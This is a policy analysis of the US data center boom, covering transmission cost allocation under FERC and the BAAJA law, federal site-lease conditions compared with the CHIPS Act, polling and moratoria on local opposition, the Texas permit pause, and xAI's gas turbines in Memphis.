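States set the rates customers pay for electricity, while FERC regulates charges for interstate transmission. PJM spreads half the cost of its largest lines across its region, so a household in Maryland helps pay for lines that serve data centers in Virginia. Maryland's ratepayer advocate challenged this arrangement at FERC, arguing that customers were paying for lines that didn't benefit them, according to Howland (2026), in *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*.

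In June 2026 FERC told regional grid operators to fix problems in how they treat large users. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026). Consumer advocates from five states objected that the PJM order didn't settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). In October the Energy Department urged FERC to have PJM track delayed and canceled projects, so that the customers responsible for new plants would pay for them.

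Congress first tried a mild federal standard. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3 in September. It would make state regulators consider charging users of 100 megawatts or more for the grid upgrades they need, but E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* notes that states could reject the standard. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) objected to singling out data centers. That objection is sensible because a smelter that needs the same new line imposes the same cost on the grid.

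BAAJA is binding and more demanding, requiring utilities to charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to lower other customers' charges. In *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs under these rules, $35 billion more than under earlier policy. The consulting firm Grid Strategies published the estimate with support from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. Evergreen Action, a climate group that backed the law, says in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) that data centers will pay more than the costs they create. In the earlier example, that resembles charging the data center for the new lines plus part of the old grid.

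BAAJA also adds a "Ratepayer Protection Floor", a set of protections for states to apply. Evergreen Action says the law protects families if a data center closes or never opens. Energy Secretary Chris Wright went further, telling reporters that under the law anyone developing a data center has "got to develop power to supply it", according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). The transmission charge alone wouldn't make developers do that. Protection from higher power prices will depend much more on what states and grid operators do about new generation.

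*Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026) projects that household bills in 2040 would be $50 to $78 a year lower than without the law. The savings come from both the data center rules and the cheaper power sources that easier permitting would let onto the grid. The projection is for the September version of the bill, and the savings would also depend on rules that FERC has yet to write.

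A high transmission charge could also drive data centers off the grid. Evergreen Action reports that developers have proposed about 90 gigawatts of on-site gas plants. A data center that never connects doesn't raise the cost of transmission lines, but it also doesn't help pay for existing ones, and it competes with utilities for gas and turbines.

### Trading land and permits for security

Paying for the grid compensates other customers, but government can ask for more when a developer wants federal land, permits or power. President Biden tried this on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. His order on AI infrastructure told the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each for frontier AI data centers. Companies would lease the sites and build the data centers at their own expense, with the goal of having them running by the end of 2027.

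Companies would have had to:

- protect the site and the models on it against theft and sabotage
- evaluate the national security risks of models they developed there
- add enough new clean power to match the data center's needs
- pay costs that might otherwise raise other customers' bills
- meet labor standards and buy some American-made chips

Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits revoked the January order. It kept the offer of federal land and added possible loans, grants and tax incentives, but dropped the clean power and model evaluation conditions. It favored gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, which can run in any weather. A day later the Energy Department named four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. Because the January order lasted only six months, nobody can say whether its conditions would have slowed construction.

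*Compute in America* (Institute for Progress, 2025) proposed a middle course. Government would create special compute zones for clusters of at least five gigawatts and use its powers over permits and financing to get them built quickly. In return, developers would have to meet much stricter security standards. Unlike the January order, the proposal makes one main demand, which is closely related to the government's reason for helping, because a country gains little from subsidizing a frontier model that a rival can steal.

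A developer will accept conditions only if they cost less than the help is worth. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus would earn its owner $4 billion a year and a federal site lets it open 12 months sooner. The government then has $4 billion of help to trade:

| Condition | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strict security | Adds 3 percent to a $40 billion project | $1.2 billion |
| Clean power | Adds $15 per megawatt-hour for 15 years, discounted at 10 percent | $1 billion |
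| American-made chips | Delay opening by six months | $2 billion |
| **Total** | | **$4.2 billion** |

With all three conditions, the developer does better on private land. Without the chip requirement, it gains $1.8 billion from the deal and the public still gets security and clean power. Conditions that cause delay reduce the offer's value fastest, because the government is offering speed.

Unlike a release licence, a site agreement can cover training and internal use. But a developer can train its most dangerous model somewhere else, and the company that owns the building may be a cloud provider with little control over the models trained or used there. Site agreements therefore can't replace a general testing law.

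BAAJA gives many kinds of projects faster federal reviews and stronger protection for their permits, without requiring security or safety tests from AI developers in return. Congress has therefore already given away much of what officials could have offered developers on permits, though officials can still bargain over federal land, loans and scarce power.

### How many conditions the CHIPS Act could carry

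The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 is the closest full-scale test of such a bargain. It provided $39 billion in incentives to build and expand chip factories in the United States. Companies that asked for more than $150 million had to submit a child care plan and agree to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. The Commerce Department also favored companies that promised to limit share buybacks. The act itself restricted recipients from expanding advanced production in China for ten years.

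Ezra Klein made these rules a leading example of everything-bagel liberalism. He argued that chip factories already cost much more in the United States than in Asia, so a program meant to close that gap shouldn't add to it. The largest grants were slow. Intel and the Taiwanese company TSMC received final awards in November 2024, 27 months after the act became law. Congress was worried enough about federal environmental review that it exempted most of the projects in October 2024.

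Defenders can reply that the factories went ahead. TSMC started building in Arizona in 2021 and began production there in late 2024. It blamed an earlier delay on a shortage of skilled workers, which a child care plan might help with. Many of the conditions required a plan or a share of future profits, so they didn't give another agency a chance to stop construction. The department also hired people with experience in finance and the chip industry to negotiate the awards.

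The act's tax credit complicates both arguments. It paid 25 percent of the cost of eligible factory investment and had far fewer conditions than the grants. TSMC then planned to spend $65 billion in Arizona, so its credit could have been worth up to $16 billion, while its grant was $6.6 billion. The factories are weak evidence that companies will tolerate many conditions, because most of the government's money may have come with few.

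Conditions hurt the rural broadband program more than they hurt CHIPS, and the broadband program had to work through every state and many small contractors. The CHIPS office could negotiate directly with a few large companies, as could an office leasing sites for frontier data centers. A leasing office can probably manage several conditions if its own staff can judge whether a company has met them. A condition that depends on another agency's consent, or on a product that barely exists, is much riskier. When Biden signed his order, American factories had only just begun to make chips as advanced as frontier AI needs, so the condition on American-made chips was poorly timed. There was a much stronger case for including security and model evaluation in the lease.

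## Answering local opposition to data centers

A county can refuse a data center even if the developer would pay for every power line it needs. Residents also object to noise, water use, lost farmland and generator exhaust, and their opposition grew quickly in 2026.

### What the polls measure

Heatmap Pro, a research service that tracks local opposition, asked the same question four times in a year: whether respondents would support or oppose a data center near their home. In August 2025, 43 percent said they would support it and 42 percent said they would oppose it. By August 2026, three-quarters were opposed, and more than six in ten strongly so, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* reports that even among Republicans, opponents outnumbered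 supporters by 43 percentage points.

Other pollsters found somewhat less opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center put it at 61 percent of adults in June and July, up from 49 percent four months earlier. Gallup found 71 percent in a poll released in May. That is higher than the 63 percent peak it recorded for nuclear plants in 2001, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. In a January survey of 8,512 adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), 39 percent said data centers were mostly bad for the environment and 4 percent said they were mostly good. *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that by September about three in five people told Pew they would not want a new data center in their community.

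Heatmap Pro's figure may be higher partly because it polled 2,045 registered voters, while Annenberg and Pew polled adults in general. The trend across Heatmap Pro's polls is more reliable than any single result because the question wording stayed the same.

Opposition looks milder in a Harvard survey that scored people's views of four kinds of nearby project from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*. An average near the middle can mean most people don't care much, or that two large groups disagree strongly. None of these polls names a specific project, so respondents can't weigh a particular site against a particular offer of tax revenue.

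### Counting bans and lost projects

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local ballot contests on data centers on November 3, 2026, and finds that voters favored limits in 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13 contests, they presumably rejected something that would have helped developers. Liu and colleagues report at least 17 "total bans", probably because they add the full and partial bans together. People rarely organize a vote on data centers in a town that is content with them, so the results are weak evidence about places that held no vote.

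By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). Some had no specific project to stop, including Independence County, Arkansas, which adopted a moratorium through 2031 (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026).

The research firm SemiAnalysis checked the moratoria project by project. About 21 gigawatts of planned data centers were in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most moratoria did not apply to a project's site, permit or timeline. A ban on new zoning applications does not affect a campus that already has its zoning. SemiAnalysis's audit left out the statewide pause on environmental permits in Texas.

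The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. Data Center Watch counted another 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The two quarters add up to 120 projects and $198 billion, but Liu and colleagues give the same dollar total for only 106 projects. If the lower count leaves out projects that appeared in both quarters, the dollar total should be lower too, unless those projects had no published value.

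The dollar totals may also exaggerate what opponents have stopped. Data Center Watch's report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers the period to March 2025, counts a project as blocked if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition. It counts a similar proposal nearby as a new project. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan in Arizona in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the area three months later, with the mayor's support. The withdrawn plan still makes up more than three-quarters of the $18 billion listed as blocked. Data Center Watch also warns that grid connections, regulation and markets contribute to delays.

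Many announced projects would never have been built, even without local opposition. Requests for large grid connections exceed a terawatt, and SemiAnalysis considers the vast majority highly speculative. But no count of blocked projects includes developers who never apply because a county is hostile.

### The Texas pause and the lawsuits

A state can stop far more data center capacity than a county can. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026, while running for re-election, he ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection and paused approvals to power up new large ones. On September 21 he also paused environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) calls this the latest in a series of escalating steps before the election.

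Even this pause may have had gaps. The watchdog group Public Citizen complained in October that the state's environmental agency was still issuing permits, and the agency replied that it was following the order (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted he would lift the pause right after the vote. His office told the agency on November 13 that the grid operator had gathered the information it needed, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. Permits resumed by November 16, eight weeks after they had stopped.

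Hinojosa has also proposed a moratorium, which would last until the legislature gives communities a voice and protects household bills. The next regular session ends on May 31, 2027, so this second pause could last much longer than Abbott's.

Developers have started to challenge local moratoria in federal court. DC Blox sued Nashville over a moratorium that blocked a data center next to the city zoo, arguing that the city had singled it out and denied it due process. Another developer sued Wixom, Michigan. Heatmap's *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) describes both cases and notes that nobody knows how many more exist, because federal court records are hard to search.

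The constitutional claims face a difficult precedent from 2002, when the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A developer has a better chance if officials acted without a study or treated a data center differently from a similar warehouse. But it may not need to win, because a small county can afford a lawsuit much less easily than a large developer can. Hill County, Texas, adopted a moratorium in May that stopped an $80 million project. The developer sued, and by mid-July the county had dropped the ban. Texas counties also have very little power over zoning, so Hill County was in a weaker position than Nashville.

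### Whether the boom refutes the abundance argument

The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* makes the strongest case that data centers undermine Klein and Thompson's argument about procedural obstacles. Companies are building enormous data centers in many states, often against neighbors' wishes, and the article concludes from this that America can build when large corporations want to. It also points out that residents defend themselves with public hearings, air quality rules and lawsuits, the same procedures that abundance advocates often want to weaken.

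The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objects that the argument serves AI firms, which use the language of abundance to get public subsidies and scarce energy. Abundance advocates want clean power to replace fossil fuels, but data centers use much of the new clean power. Officials then cite the urgency of AI as a reason to burn more gas and coal.

The New Republic adds that much of the movement's money comes from people close to the technology industry. That is a reason to check which reforms the movement pushes, but it doesn't show that a given reform is bad. A rule that delays apartments for four years does the same harm whoever pays for the report about it. The magazine cites xAI's data center in Memphis as an example of what happens without procedural obstacles.

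### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

In June 2024 local business leaders announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would put a supercomputer called Colossus in a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis. It was running by September. The local utility could at first supply only a fraction of the power it needed, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The site is close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that already had several industrial polluters nearby.

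Few people knew the terms. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, according to The New Republic, and some city council members knew nothing about xAI's operations.

In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines. The mayor said only 15 were in use, but a thermal camera showed heat coming from 33. None had an air permit, and the county health department held that turbines didn't need one if they stayed in one place for less than 364 days. The law center replied that this exemption did not cover turbines that large. It estimated that the 35 turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which form smog and irritate the lungs.

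The civil rights group NAACP announced in June 2025 that it intended to sue. On July 2 the county approved 15 turbines until January 2, 2027, with pollution controls and a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is about 6 tons per turbine, compared with at least 34 in the law center's estimate. The permit therefore required a large cut in pollution, and the data center kept running.

The pollution measurements are less clear than either side suggests. The city tested the air at three places in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels, but it tested on only two days and did not measure ozone. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide near the site was 79 percent higher than before xAI arrived. But peaks rise more easily than averages, and a satellite measures the whole column of air rather than what people breathe at street level.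 Neither result shows how much illness the turbines caused.

In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the view that portable turbines like these are exempt from permits. By then the dispute had spread across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had installed more turbines for a second data center. In February the NAACP gave notice that it would sue over those as well, and in March Mississippi regulators approved a permit for 41 turbines. No court had ruled on either site by that spring. The Memphis permit expires on January 2, 2027, so xAI needs a new one to keep those turbines running after that.

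The Memphis case supports The New Republic's claim that procedures protect people, since emissions limits came only with the permit. It is weaker evidence that more hearings and lawsuits are the answer. A single competent office willing to tell xAI in the summer of 2024 that it needed a permit could have protected Boxtown a year earlier. The failure looks like a shortage of state capacity, which abundance advocates also want to fix.

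So much on-site power is planned for data centers that few regulators will be able to treat the next case as an exception. SemiAnalysis counts 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site power equipment for AI. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that the gas plants now planned at American data centers would raise the power sector's emissions by about 10 percent. They also report that in summer 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency exempted off-grid plants from some acid rain rules.

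### What private money can get past

Abundance advocates can reply that data centers avoid obstacles that stop other projects. A developer usually needs approval from only one county and can choose which. If each county has a 30 percent chance of approving, a developer who tries five has an 83 percent chance of finding a site. A railway through five such counties needs approval from all of them, and the chance of getting it is about 0.2 percent. Apartment builders can't simply move to a more receptive county either, because they have to build where people want to live.

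Data center builders can also afford to spend heavily to avoid delays. The one-gigawatt campus in the earlier example earns its owner $4 billion a year, so an extra $200 million for land, lawyers and generators pays for itself if the campus opens three weeks sooner. A housing association with a $40 million building has no such budget. The boom therefore shows that very rich and mobile builders can cope with American procedures, which is consistent with Klein and Thompson's argument.

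The power supply is a better test, because a data center that wants grid power depends on how much the grid can supply. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the grid can't add capacity fast enough, and projects that on-site power will supply more than half of each year's new data centers by 2028. xAI's trailer-mounted gas turbines in Memphis were an early result of that shortage. Cleaner plants and new power lines would have been better for Boxtown, but according to the abundance argument, they are too slow to build.

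The critics are still right that the abundance argument has an important gap, because it covers how to build in much more depth than who should live next to the result. A county can fairly ask Klein's own question, an abundance of what, about a data center. Residents may be sensible to refuse one if they would bear the noise and exhaust while customers elsewhere got the benefit.

### What a government can do about a refusal

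*Leaders Pivoting on Data Centers Require More Than Roads, Water, and Power* (Sonnenfeld, Siegel and Henriques, 2026) describes the problem as one of concentrated costs and scattered benefits. Governments have several ways to deal with it and can combine most of them.

| Response | When it works best | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Override the refusal | The project has only one possible site | Voters remove the officials who did it |
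| Compensate residents | The losses are easy to price | The money goes to the county, not the neighbors |
| Community benefit agreement | Residents want specific changes | The groups that sign don't speak for the neighbors |
| Disclosure | Secrecy is a large part of the grievance | It comes after officials have made up their minds |
| Accept the refusal | Other sites are nearly as good | Every county refuses |

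The federal government can do little by itself to override a local refusal, since BAAJA leaves zoning to states and counties. States have more power because local governments get their authority from the state. New York has an office that can approve energy projects over local objections, though its opponents want to abolish it. A state can also overrule a local government that wants data centers. Umatilla, Oregon, which has more than 20 data centers in operation or development, declared a state of emergency in October 2026 over the revenue it expected to lose from the governor's pause on permits (Heatmap, *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency*, 2026).

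Developers can easily afford compensation. If 5,000 households live close enough to a one-gigawatt campus to hear it, paying each $10,000 costs $50 million, less than five days of the campus's earnings. But offering money can reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store. About half said yes. When the interviewers added a yearly payment, only a quarter did, perhaps because accepting the store then seemed like taking a bribe rather than doing a civic duty, or because the offer suggested that the store was dangerous.

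Tax revenue seems to cause less offense. Data centers supply up to 31 percent of local revenue in Loudoun County, according to Sonnenfeld and colleagues, though even Loudoun no longer approves them automatically. But a county spends its taxes everywhere, while the people living next to a data center get the noise. Memphis addressed this in 2025 by reserving a quarter of xAI's city property taxes for neighborhoods within five miles of the site.

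A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises local groups specific things in return for their support. For a data center, these could include a noise limit at the property line, a cap on water use and a ban on testing generators at night. A good agreement specifies who will take the measurements and what the developer will pay for each violation. Under an August 2026 order by Governor Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania won't review a data center's permits until the developer makes binding commitments to community standards.

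Shapiro's order also bans nondisclosure agreements, and Amazon has stopped using them for its data centers. Developers' one good reason for secrecy is that a landowner who knows Amazon is the buyer will ask for a higher price. That reason no longer applies once the developer has an option to buy the land. A state could allow confidentiality until then, and require the developer to publish its expected power and water use, generators and tax breaks at least 90 days before any vote. Earlier disclosure gives opponents more time to organize, but residents who learn of a secret deal late have another reason to oppose it.

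Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* favors regulating how companies build data centers over pausing construction, partly because a pause doesn't reduce the demand for computing. But the country loses little by letting a county refuse a data center if the developer can find another county. The case for overriding a county's refusal is much stronger for a power line, because a single county on the only practical route can stop a project that serves millions of people.

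### How much capacity refusals could remove

In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) forecast that the United States will add 62.2 gigawatts of data centers in 2028, most of which had not started construction when they wrote. Two days before the midterms, they estimated that about 30 gigawatts would be exposed to state pauses if every candidate for governor who favored one won, and 5.7 gigawatts if their less restrictive opponents won. They count a project as exposed if it is in a state that might stop issuing permits, whether or not the project still needs one.

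The lower figure, 5.7 gigawatts, was based on Abbott winning, so Hinojosa's victory rules it out. Texas accounts for close to 30 percent of the 2028 forecast, or about 18 gigawatts. Adding that to the 5.7 gives roughly 24 gigawatts exposed, before counting any other state where a supporter of a pause won. The loss depends on how much of that capacity still needs a permit when a pause begins. Local moratoria delayed about 11 percent of the capacity in their areas.

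| Assumption | Exposed | Share that slips | Missing in 2028 | Part of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local moratoria only | 21 GW | 11% | 2.3 GW | 4% |
| State pauses with as many gaps as local ones | 24 GW | 11% | 2.6 GW | 4% |
| State pauses that catch half the capacity | 24 GW | 50% | 12 GW | 19% |
| Every proposed state pause, with no gaps | 30 GW | 100% | 30 GW | 48% |

Refusals by counties and cities alone would therefore remove only a few gigawatts. A long pause in Texas could remove several times as much, because it would also stop the air permits for on-site gas plants, which developers use to avoid waiting for the grid. The outcome in the bottom row is very unlikely, since some projects already have their permits and some governors will settle for imposing conditions.

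The forecast may be too high. In *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), SemiAnalysis defends its numbers against an investor who expected little more than half as much construction in 2027. If shortages of turbines or chips would have delayed a campus anyway, a permit pause of the same length would remove no additional capacity. Some of the missing capacity would also come online in 2029 or in another state instead.
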